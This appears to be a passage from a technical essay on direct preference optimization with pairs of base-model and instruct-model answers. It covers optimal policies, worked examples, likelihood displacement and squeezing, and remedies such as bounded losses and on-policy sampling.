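A developer who samples the two models separately meets the independence condition. Pairing an answer with its own rewrite breaks it, because the second answer then depends on the first. Filtering the pairs doesn't change the optimum if the filter ignores which model wrote each answer and the remaining pairs still connect all the answers through a chain of comparisons. Dropping pairs with very unequal lengths, for example, removes y₁-over-y₂ and y₂-over-y₁ in the same proportion, so the odds among the remaining pairs don't change. Length filters may still help real training.

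**Shared support.** The support of a distribution is the set of answers with non-zero probability. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists a common support and a finite Z among the conditions for a unique optimum. Language models give every token some probability, so base and instruct models share a support in principle, but many sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, which can make the supports differ. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) argue that preferred and non-preferred answers are likely to have different supports, and that the ratio between the two distributions may then diverge. They modify a different method, direct density ratio optimization, by replacing the denominator with a mixture of both distributions, so the ratio cannot exceed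 a fixed limit. This makes training more stable, but their method aims to reproduce p⁺, which would still be the base model if base answers were on the preferred side.

The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference model gives an answer zero probability and poorly calibrated where it gives a very small one. If the reference is one of the two models in the pair, it usually gives the other model's answers a very small probability, so their implicit rewards are poorly calibrated.

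The distributions p⁺ and p⁻ describe the answers as the developer collected them, including the effects of the prompt format and sampling settings. If the reference is the base model but processes the base answers in a different format from the one used to collect them, its distribution differs from p⁻. The two then no longer cancel, and the optimum isn't exactly the instruct model even in the simplest case below.

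With unlimited data and a separate set of free probabilities for each prompt, the frequency of each comparison wouldn't matter. But real models share weights across prompts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model cannot represent the true scores, DPO finds the closest scores the model can represent, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. In base-instruct pairs, differences in style recur on nearly every prompt, so a limited model would fit those first and make its errors on rarer differences in content.

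### Four combinations of reference and label

With the base or instruct model as the reference, every optimum has the form

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1−λ) · π_inst(y)^λ

The number λ (lambda) is a position on a line with the base model at 0 and the instruct model at 1. Values in between are blends of the two. Values above 1 exaggerate what sets the instruct model apart from the base model, and values below 0 move past the base model, away from the instruct model.

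| Reference model | Pairs | λ | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct-over-base | 1/β | 0.5 | 1 (instruct) | 2 |
| Instruct | Instruct-over-base | 1 + 1/β | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Instruct | Base-over-instruct | 1 − 1/β | 0.5 | 0 (base) | −1 |
| Base | Base-over-instruct | −1/β | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

With a base reference, instruct-over-base pairs and β = 1, the reference cancels the denominator of the ratio, so the optimal policy is the instruct model, which the developer already has. A higher β gives a policy between the base and instruct models, and a lower β moves the policy past the instruct model. At β = 0.1, λ is 10.

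With the instruct model as the reference, the same pairs push the policy past the instruct model at every value of β, because training starts there and the pairs favour moving further from the base model. This is the more natural setup for improving an existing instruct model, and it strengthens whatever post-training added, including the polite openings and closing offers.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, study DPO when the chosen answers come from the reference model, and ask which rejected answers would lead to a given target. Their answer is the same formula solved for p⁻:

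p⁻(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_ref(y) / π*(y) )^β

They tested the derivation on a synthetic problem with a fixed set of outcomes instead of text. They drew chosen outcomes from a random reference distribution and rejected ones from the distribution the formula prescribed. DPO converged on the predicted target and came closer to it than four rival objectives did. This supports the derivation where its assumptions hold, but doesn't show that it holds for real text.

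The formula also implies that base-model answers suit the rejected side only when the developer wants a model further from the base model than the instruct model already is. To make an instruct model more varied while still using its answers as the chosen side, a developer would need rejected answers from a source even more repetitive than the instruct model.

Base-over-instruct pairs with an instruct reference lead back towards the base model. At β = 1 they reach it. Above 1 they stop at a blend, and below 1 they overshoot into answers that are unusually typical of a base model. Another way of writing the objective, also from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows why 1 is the turning point. For this combination, the optimal policy minimizes

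KL(π* ‖ π_base) + (β − 1) · KL(π* ‖ π_inst)

The objective penalizes distance from both models when β is above 1. Below 1, the second term turns negative, and the objective rewards distance from the instruct model. At the usual β of 0.1, λ is −9, so the objective favours a policy far from a well-behaved base model.

Base-over-instruct pairs with a base reference exaggerate the base model at every β, and it's hard to think of a reason to want that.

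### An example with three answers

Suppose a model has only three possible replies to the earlier request for a bakery name: the canonical "Sea Breeze Bakery", the valid but rare "Gull & Grain", and an off-format reply that runs on into a question about a dog groomer. The instruct model gives these replies probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. All the trained policies in this table use the instruct model as their reference.

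| Policy | Canonical | Valid but rare | Off-format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Base model | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Base-over-instruct, β = 2 | 0.695 | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Base-over-instruct, β = 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Base-over-instruct, β = 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.936 |
| Instruct-over-base, β = 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

For the β = 2 row, the ratios of the base model's probabilities to the instruct model's are 1/3, 10/3 and 40. Since 1/β is 0.5, the next step is to multiply the square roots of these ratios by the instruct model's probabilities, which gives 0.520, 0.164 and 0.063. Dividing each result by their sum gives the row.

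This is the best of the base-over-instruct outcomes. The rare name's share more than doubles, and someone who asks ten times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once, up from 61% with the instruct model. But the share of off-format replies rises from 1% to 8.5%, which is probably too many for a product. Four replies in ten are unusable at β = 1, and more than nine in ten at β = 0.5, where the rare name is also less common than it was before training. A diversity score might not reveal the problem, because real off-format text varies widely and could score as very diverse.

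Instruct-over-base pairs have the opposite effect. Off-format replies almost disappear, but so does the rare name. Someone who asks ten times now has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The model becomes both more dependable and more repetitive because off-format replies and the rare name are both more typical of the base model, and the pairs give DPO no other information about them.

For base-over-instruct pairs, adjusting β can't raise the rare name's probability above about 0.30, because the off-format reply has a higher ratio (40 against 3.3) and always gains faster as β falls. As β approaches 0, the optimum puts all its probability on the answer with the highest ratio, which is the off-format reply if the base model's answers are chosen and the canonical name if the instruct model's are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls a similar outcome in RLHF without a KL penalty "preference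 collapse".

Changing the chosen distribution works better. If the developer removes off-format replies from the base model's side before pairing, the remaining answers split evenly between the two valid names. The optimum is then 0.50, 0.50 and 0 at β = 1, and 0.76, 0.24 and 0 at β = 2. Off-format replies get no probability because the filter depends on the answers themselves, not on which model wrote them. Even so, with β = 0.1 the optimal policy would suggest the unusual name "Gull & Grain" practically every time, which is no more varied than always suggesting the obvious one.

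### Using the same ratio to generate text

A developer with both models can apply the ratio while generating text, without training anything. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 do this in slightly different ways.

Contrastive decoding takes a large model's log-probability for each possible next token and subtracts a constant times a small model's. Using the instruct model in place of the large model and the base model in place of the small one would resemble DPO with an instruct reference and pairs in which the instruct answer is preferred to the base answer. Apart from an overall temperature, the two calculations agree for each token when the constant equals 1/(1 + β).

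Emulated fine-tuning brings in a third model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, started from the fact that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, namely the log-ratio between it and its base model. They then added a small model's log-ratio to a larger base model:

log-probabilities of Llama-2-base 70B + (Llama-2-chat 7B − Llama-2-base 7B)

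The large model supplies knowledge, and the difference between the small models supplies assistant behavior. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on three model families, with 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On average, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small fine-tuned model and a large one. Scaling up pretraining mostly improved accuracy, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness.

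Proxy tuning, published in 2024, makes the same correction to a large model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities.

DPO has the same target as emulated fine-tuning if a developer trains a large base model on pairs that prefer a small instruct model's answers to a small base model's, with the large base model as the reference and β = 1. The optimum is the large base model's distribution multiplied by the ratio of the small instruct model's probabilities to the small base model's. This target is more useful than any in the table of four combinations, because the developer doesn't already have a model that matches it.

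Decoding only approximates the optimum, however. The DPO formula reweights whole answers, whereas these methods reweight and normalize one token at a time, so they can't account for how a sentence is likely to end. They also need several models in memory for every reply. But the developer can set the exponent directly and change it between replies. To preview the target of base-over-instruct training, a developer could average the two models' log-probabilities at each token, which approximates β = 2, and read a few dozen samples. If the samples are unusable, training closer to the optimum is unlikely to help.

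*Dr. SoW* (2024) labels preference data by scoring each answer with the log-ratio between a stronger and a weaker model and preferring the answer with the higher score. In the bakery example, the ratio of instruct to base probability is 3 for the canonical name, 0.3 for the rare one and 0.025 for the off-format reply. This method would rank the canonical name first every time, even in pairs where the base model wrote it. That removes the randomness of labelling by source, but the rare name still loses to the canonical one. Because the same answer always wins a given comparison, the preference odds are infinite, so DPO has no finite optimum.

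### When the two sources are easy to tell apart

In the bakery example, the two models give identical answers in 30% of pairs, and no classifier can do better than chance on those pairs. Because of this overlap, the average loss cannot fall below 0.327 in either direction, and a specific, finite policy reaches that minimum.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and almost never repeat. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyzed the extreme case, in which every answer appears in only one pair and the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. Each chosen answer then wins its only comparison, so its win rate is 100%. To match that rate, DPO has to make the gap in implicit reward between the two answers infinite, which means driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. This happens for every positive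 β, though a larger β can slow it down.

A language model can't adjust each answer's probability separately, but it can still keep lowering the DPO loss if some score it can compute ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one in every training pair. Each doubling of that score lowers the loss further. Style could provide such a score, as formatting marks did for Curci and colleagues' extreme pair of models, and a large network trained on base-instruct pairs has many more cues to combine.

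Even an imperfect cue produces an enormous optimum at the usual β. If a model learned only to recognize what the Pangram detector recognizes, that detector's flag rates for post-trained and base text would put the ideal gap in implicit reward between flagged and unflagged text at

log(0.985 / 0.092) − log(0.015 / 0.908) ≈ 6.5

At β = 0.1, this corresponds to a difference of 65 in log-probability, or a factor of about 10²⁸. Training on instruct-over-base pairs would reduce the probability of text that sounds like a person, relative to text that sounds like an assistant, by that factor. Training on base-over-instruct pairs would shift the ratio by the same factor in the opposite direction.

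No ordinary training run gets that far, because progress slows as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, a pair has about 1/75 of its original influence on the update. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score and a constant learning rate, each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. The margin is therefore still growing when training stops, and its final size depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on β. Lambert's description of β as fixing the distance between the trained model and the reference is true of the ideal optimum, but when the sources are this easy to separate, two runs with the same pairs and the same β can end at very different distances from the reference. He also recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

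Stopping training early moves the model unevenly towards the chosen model. At the start, every pair has equal weight, so differences that recur across pairs add up, while those that vary from prompt to prompt mostly cancel out. With base-over-instruct pairs, the recurring differences are probably casual wording and ragged endings, while an unexpected bakery name would mostly cancel out. The model may therefore pick up the base model's style well before it recovers much of the base model's range of ideas. The training loss falls whether the model is learning style or range, so a developer would have to sample answers from each checkpoint and count how many are both usable and different.

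## Why can actual training depart from that policy?

DPO would reach the optimal policy if it had unlimited data and could set each answer's probability separately. A real run makes small updates to weights that all answers share, and many different updates lower the loss equally well. Some of these make the chosen answers less likely, and some raise the probability of text that appears in no pair.

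### Both answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin. In the earlier worked example with β = 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2, the rejected one's fell by 8, and the loss dropped to 0.313. If the two log-probabilities had instead fallen by 5 and 15, the loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would be about 1/150 as probable as before.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that training can minimize the DPO loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, almost regardless of what happens to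 the chosen answer. A log-probability also cannot rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so a very large margin has to come mostly from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured a severe case. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model that had already been through SFT, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90, but that of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, or 14.45 more, which improved the DPO loss. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell even further, by 27.55. Only text made of the model's own most probable tokens rose in log-probability, by 5.85.

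The effect of a drop in an answer's log-probability depends on where in the answer it occurs. A drop of 5 spread evenly over 200 tokens is 0.025 per token, which nobody reading samples would notice. If the whole drop falls on the first token, an opening that the model used 90% of the time will appear in fewer than 1% of its replies.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers one token's probability, most of the freed probability goes to whichever token was already most likely, and less likely tokens tend to lose probability too.

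The reason lies in how a model turns logits into probabilities. Write πₖ for the current probability of token k and η for the step size. If training adjusts the logits directly, a step against a rejected token changes them as follows:

- the rejected token's logit changes by η · (πₖ − 1), which is a decrease;
- every other token's logit rises by η · πₖ, in proportion to its own probability.

The most likely word therefore gets the biggest increase. Suppose a rejected answer to the bakery prompt has reached "You could call it", and the instruct model has four possible next words. This example uses invented probabilities for the words before training and a step size of 1.

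| Next word | Before | After a step against "Salt" | After a step against "Sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 90.0% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Harbour | 8.0% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Gull | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Salt | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Pushing down "Salt" lowers its own probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but moves more than five points from "Harbour" and "Gull", which nobody rejected, to "Sea". Pushing down "Sea" instead raises the probability of all three alternatives. So the damage is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely and another token has a high probability. Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for simple classifiers and then tracked a range of answers during DPO on language models. None of the answers similar to the chosen or rejected ones became more likely.

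The upward push on the chosen answer offsets squeezing only where both answers share the same preceding text. There, the upward and downward pushes apply to the same logits and the terms in πₖ cancel, leaving only a rise in the chosen token's logit and a fall in the rejected token's. After the answers diverge, each position in the rejected answer gets only the downward push. Base and instruct answers usually diverge within a few words, so almost the whole rejected answer is exposed to squeezing.

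The chosen answer's probability falls because the model computes all its logits from shared weights, so training against one answer also lowers similar ones. If the model could set its logits separately in every context, the chosen answer's probability would rise. Razin and colleagues showed this effect using a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose sharply. A model scores each word by comparing an internal vector with that word's own vector. To separate "No" from "Never", training moves the internal vector along the difference between the two words' vectors. Their shared negative meaning largely cancels out of that difference, and the vector for "Yes" can align with what remains better than the vector for "No" does.

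For longer answers, the team derived a similarity score from the same reasoning:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the dot is the inner product. A high score predicts displacement. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score range, and the fall in the chosen answers' probability followed the score ranking exactly. Training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was not a useful predictor of displacement.

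In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead describe the lost probability as dispersing at random over answers that appear nowhere in the data. They built a small problem with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, two of which never occurred in a pair. The chosen answers gained probability at first but declined as training continued, and the two unseen answers picked up the probability. This is compatible with squeezing, since a model's most probable text is usually also absent from the pairs, but a problem with only two unseen answers can't show whether the dispersion is random. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements fit Ren and Sutherland's account better, because unrelated answers as a group lost a lot of probability.

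Yan and colleagues also argue that rejected answers fall faster because the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger than that for the chosen answer's by a factor of π(y⁺)/π(y⁻), which grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But with respect to log-probability, the two gradients are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. The ceiling on log-probabilities and the shared weights better explain the imbalance.

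### A base answer under an instruct starting model

When training starts from the instruct model, which is also the reference, and the base answer is the rejected one, there is little to unlearn because the model would almost never have written that answer. But the DPO loss measures only change relative to the reference, so every pair starts with the same loss, even if the model already assigns its own answer a trillion times the probability of the base answer. Training therefore starts by pushing at full strength against text that is already unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in models that process images as well as text, where squeezing came from "easy negatives", pairs whose loss is small but whose push on the rejected answer is still large enough to cause instability.

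Most of a base answer's tokens may be quite likely under the instruct model, so squeezing would concentrate on the few unlikely ones, such as a casual opening or the start of a stray anecdote. At those points, the instruct model's usual phrasing becomes more likely. The optimal policy for these pairs also favors typical instruct answers, but only because it raises the probability of any answer the instruct model writes more often than the base model does, even a rare one. Squeezing raises the probability of whatever is already most common. A rare answer in perfect assistant style would therefore become more likely under the optimal policy but less likely under squeezing.

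A longer rejected answer adds to the risk. The internal vectors of current models nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so the extra length raises S⁻ and with it the CHES score. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected answer was often the longer one in their worst pairs. A base answer that runs on into a new question therefore makes a poor rejected answer, and trimming it should help.

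When the base answer is the chosen one, the rejected answer comes from the instruct model, so it is on-policy at the start and squeezing is much weaker. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains what happens when the rejected answers always come from the current model. While margins are small, every pair has about the same weight in the DPO gradient. The part of the gradient that pushes rejected answers down then averages to zero over the model's own answers, because probabilities always sum to 1 and no step can raise or lower them all at once. This leaves ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference.

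The experimental results are consistent with this derivation. With identical chosen answers, DPO with freshly sampled rejected answers won 37.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, and plain SFT won 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The experiments didn't use base-instruct pairs, but the derivation doesn't depend on who wrote the chosen answers. Base-over-instruct training from the instruct model should therefore begin much like SFT on base answers, and instruct-over-base training from the base model should begin like SFT on instruct answers, which is an ordinary way to copy a model.

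The equivalence lasts only while the rejected answers remain typical of the model. If a developer generates the pairs once and reuses them, training will eventually be lowering the probability of instruct answers that the model no longer favors, and the probability they lose can go to other phrasings in the same assistant style. This may partly explain Yuan and colleagues' finding that DPO with human answers chosen over instruct answers left much of the instruct style in place, while SFT on the same human answers removed it.

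Pairs in which both answers refuse are a separate danger. Razin and colleagues trained two instruct models on their own answers to unsafe prompts, always preferring a refusal to a non-refusal. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. The training was meant only to increase refusals, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both answers would refuse in 38% to 48% of base-instruct pairs built from harmful prompts, based on the average refusal rates that Kissane and colleagues measured. A curt base refusal may differ enough from a polite instruct one to avoid a similar drop, but nobody seems to have tested this.

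### Chosen answers matter more than rejected ones

For the main experiment in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and their co-authors started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT and collected answers to prompts from two public datasets, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers then held one side of the preference pairs fixed and varied the other. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length and averaged over three runs.

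| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answers from low to best raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers and keeping the best chosen ones moved it by at most 2.9. The rejected answers still had some effect on this dataset, since worse ones fairly regularly gave slightly better models.

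Improving the chosen answers also widens the gap between them and the rejected answers, so the researchers ran a second test to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

This experiment sorted answers by score, not by whether a base or instruct model wrote them, so it is only indirect evidence about base/instruct pairs. For instruct-over-base pairs, it suggests that the instruct answers limit what training can achieve, and that picking the best of several instruct answers would help more than finding worse base ones. It is less encouraging for base-over-instruct pairs, because the base model supplies the chosen answers, which matter more than the rejected ones. When the chosen answers were low-tier ones from Open Assistant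 2, the share of IFEval instructions the model followed fell from 74.3% to 66.5%, and strong rejected answers can't make up for that kind of loss.

The rejected answers may matter more for prompts unlike those in training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of chosen answers and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The first part accounted for most of the model's movement towards the target answers. The second had no clear effect on prompts like those in training, but later in the run it affected answers to unfamiliar prompts, which may help explain why DPO sometimes generalizes better than SFT.

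### When does a contrast carry over to new prompts?

A model can learn to rank one source above another without writing like the one it ranks higher. In informal experiments discussed on an online forum in 2026, one participant generated ordinary and pirate-speech answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran DPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with the pirate answers as the chosen responses. The trained model mostly didn't talk like a pirate. Longer training, a higher learning rate and a modified loss did little to help. Lowering β worked best, but the pirate speech was still inconsistent, and the model now gave broken answers to ordinary instructions and mathematics problems.

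A second participant got the same negative result with the same model, then added a request to play a fictional character to every training and test prompt. With that request added, a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, answered like a pirate on about 60% of held-out prompts.

This probably happens because the loss rewards relative change, while behavior depends on absolute probability. As an invented example, suppose a model begins one reply in a trillion in pirate speech, and training multiplies the odds by 22,000, which adds 10 to the log-odds. The model would still do so only about once in 45 million replies. If the wording of the prompt first raises the starting rate to one in 10,000, the same training raises it to 69%. A lower β also works, but by forcing a much larger change. At β = 0.01, the log-ratios have to differ by 100 instead of 10 to reach the same loss, and a change that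 large also damages other behavior.

The 60% figure is only suggestive, because the second participant changed the prompt and the model at the same time. Some of those answers might have been pirates even without training, since a pirate is an obvious fictional character to play. Both experiments are analogous to base-over-instruct pairs, in which the chosen voice is similarly rare under the starting model.

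Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, had much more success with a similar contrast. They gave instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received about ten first-person statements describing the character and wrote the chosen answers in that voice. The model in training wrote the rejected answers to the same prompts without those statements. Each answer's label depends on its source, but both sources are instruct models, one of them with a special prompt. After DPO, each model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character, and the researchers trained it on those with SFT.

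The characters carried over to unfamiliar prompts and were harder to dislodge than characters set by a system prompt. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the character, scored by F1, where 1 is perfect. After DPO alone, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the second stage, they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Training mostly preserved general ability, except with a malicious character that gave wrong answers by design.

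Several things could account for the difference from the pirate experiments. Maiya and colleagues used β = 0.1, but they wrote extra prompts to bring out each character and penalized drift from the reference at every token. They also added a supervised loss on the chosen answers with a weight of 0.1. Cho and colleagues analyze a form of this loss in which the upward push on a chosen answer has strength β · σ(−m) + α, where m is the margin and α is the supervised loss's weight. At the start of training, DPO contributes 0.05 and the supervised loss contributes 0.1. If the supervised loss sums over tokens, as it does in that form, it provides two-thirds of the initial push, and its share grows as the margin does. If it averages over tokens instead, its share is much smaller.

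A contrast that a developer trains in chat may show up only weakly in other settings. An informal replication in 2026 reproduced the chat results for ten of these characters, then had the same models work as agents, using tools in a loop until they sent an email. The classifier's scores fell from 0.86–0.94 on chat replies to 0.29–0.55 on the emails. With DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18–0.26, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. Much of the character came back when the models drafted emails without the tool-use setup, which suggests that the setup caused most of the loss. The classifier may also be worse at classifying emails, since it was trained on chat replies.

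Pushing hard towards improbable chosen answers can also change the model too much. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching refusals to Index-1.9B-Chat, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Either people wrote the chosen refusals, or the SFT model wrote them itself after a system prompt told it to refuse. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their wording low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other skills, while training on its own refusals had neither effect. Li and colleagues give no figures for this, and human refusals are only an analogue of base answers. Still, a raw base answer on the chosen side has the same basic problem, since much of its improbability under an instruct model comes from its wording.

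### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest fix is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answer, α · (−log π(y⁺)), to the DPO loss, which directly rewards making that answer more probable. But α is hard to set. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part starts out 20 times as strong as DPO's own upward push. In Cho and colleagues' analysis of a single pair, values of 0.1 or less left DPO's problem in place, while a value of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a supervised loss prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) increased refusals more. That filter takes little compute but discards most of the data, and keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the problem back.

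Keeping chosen answers probable isn't a good goal in itself. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained instruct models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using three preference losses, with six settings for each. The best models were not the ones that gave chosen answers the highest probability or had the widest margins. Higher probability was associated with better recall of facts, while slightly lower probability was associated with more varied output and better performance on new prompts. A strong supervised loss on instruct-over-base pairs could therefore make the model's output even less varied. On base-over-instruct pairs, it would train the model to reproduce the whole base answer, including the stray anecdote.

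**Bounded and anchored losses.** Other methods limit how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin, so there is no reward for going further. Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term across all pairs. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO weakens it pair by pair, and only once the rejected answer has become very unlikely. They compared these methods on Pythia-410M, with this result (changes in log-probability):

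| Method | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

The three methods that protected the chosen answers all ended with a much smaller gap. Mouiche and Bahi argue that the smaller gap matters little, and judge models generally preferred the answers of gated models. But the gate might react late to base answers. One version uses the average token probability and another uses the lowest tenth of tokens. A base answer with only a dozen improbable tokens out of 200 could pass both checks until training had already lowered its probability.

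Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture, λ · π(y⁻) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻), where λ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the λ that marks a position between the base and instruct models. With λ = 0.5, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero only halves the mixture. At β = 0.1, that lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.659, and any further decrease has to come from making the chosen answer more probable. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer keeps at least half its starting probability as long as the loss never rises. An earlier method, DPO-Positive, which is the modified loss that failed in the pirate example, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer falls below its starting probability, but its loss still keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

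Bounded losses no longer train the model toward the optimal policy in the DPO formula. This is an advantage for base-over-instruct pairs at the usual β, because that policy is unusable. But with Bounded DPO, as with the supervised loss, the model lowers the loss mainly by copying the chosen answers, so the result is only as good as the base answers the developer selects.

Ren and Sutherland suggest running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones start out more probable, and found that this improved the final model. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, however, the chosen answers still fell by 12.20. The method also has a drawback when the rejected answers come from a base model, because it trains an instruct model to write like a base model and then relies on DPO to undo that.

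Sampling both answers from the model being trained, known as on-policy sampling, avoids most of the squeezing because neither answer starts out improbable. In Yan and colleagues' miniature problem, it had the mildest side effects, and the best answer reached a probability of about 0.6. A small share of on-policy answers can also help. When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* made 10% of the UltraFeedback data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

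With on-policy data, the developer has to keep generating new answers as the model changes. When one model writes both answers, their source can't be used to label one as preferred, so a judge or reward model has to compare them. On-policy data also doesn't fully remove the problem. The pairs that made Llama refuse less were on-policy, and *SPS* (2026) reports squeezing in reinforcement learning too, where the model learns from its own samples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) recommends looking for ways to make off-policy data behave more like on-policy data, because off-policy data will always be more plentiful. One way to attempt this is to have the instruct model rewrite base answers before pairing them, as ReDiPO does.

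## Does preferring the more capable source's answers improve the trained model?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of DPO on pairs that always prefer an instruct model's answer to its base model's. Such a test would compare the result with training on reversed labels and with SFT on the chosen answers alone. The closest experiments make these comparisons with two instruct models of different strength. In most of them, always choosing the stronger model's answers improves the trained model, sometimes only slightly and sometimes enough that its answers are better than the chosen ones. How far these results apply to instruct-over-base pairs depends on whether a base model is weaker than its instruct version in the same way that a small instruct model is weaker than a large one.

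### Early uses of source labels

Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Post-training Large Language Models on Data Curriculum*, paired answers from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and always labelled the stronger model's answer as preferred. DPO on these pairs greatly improved the trained model after more SFT on the strong answers had stopped helping.

In 2024, Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. They took the chosen answers from an existing SFT dataset and the rejected answers from the starting model. After training on these pairs, they generated new rejected answers with the updated model and repeated the process. The model stops improving once its answers match the dataset's. If a developer started from the base model and replaced the dataset with an instruct model's answers, SPIN's first round would train on pairs that prefer instruct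 answers to base answers, with the base model as the reference. At β = 1, the optimum for that round would be the instruct model itself.

In both methods, the chosen answers came from a better source than the model in training, so imitation could explain part of the improvement.

### Can a model learn from answers no better than its own?

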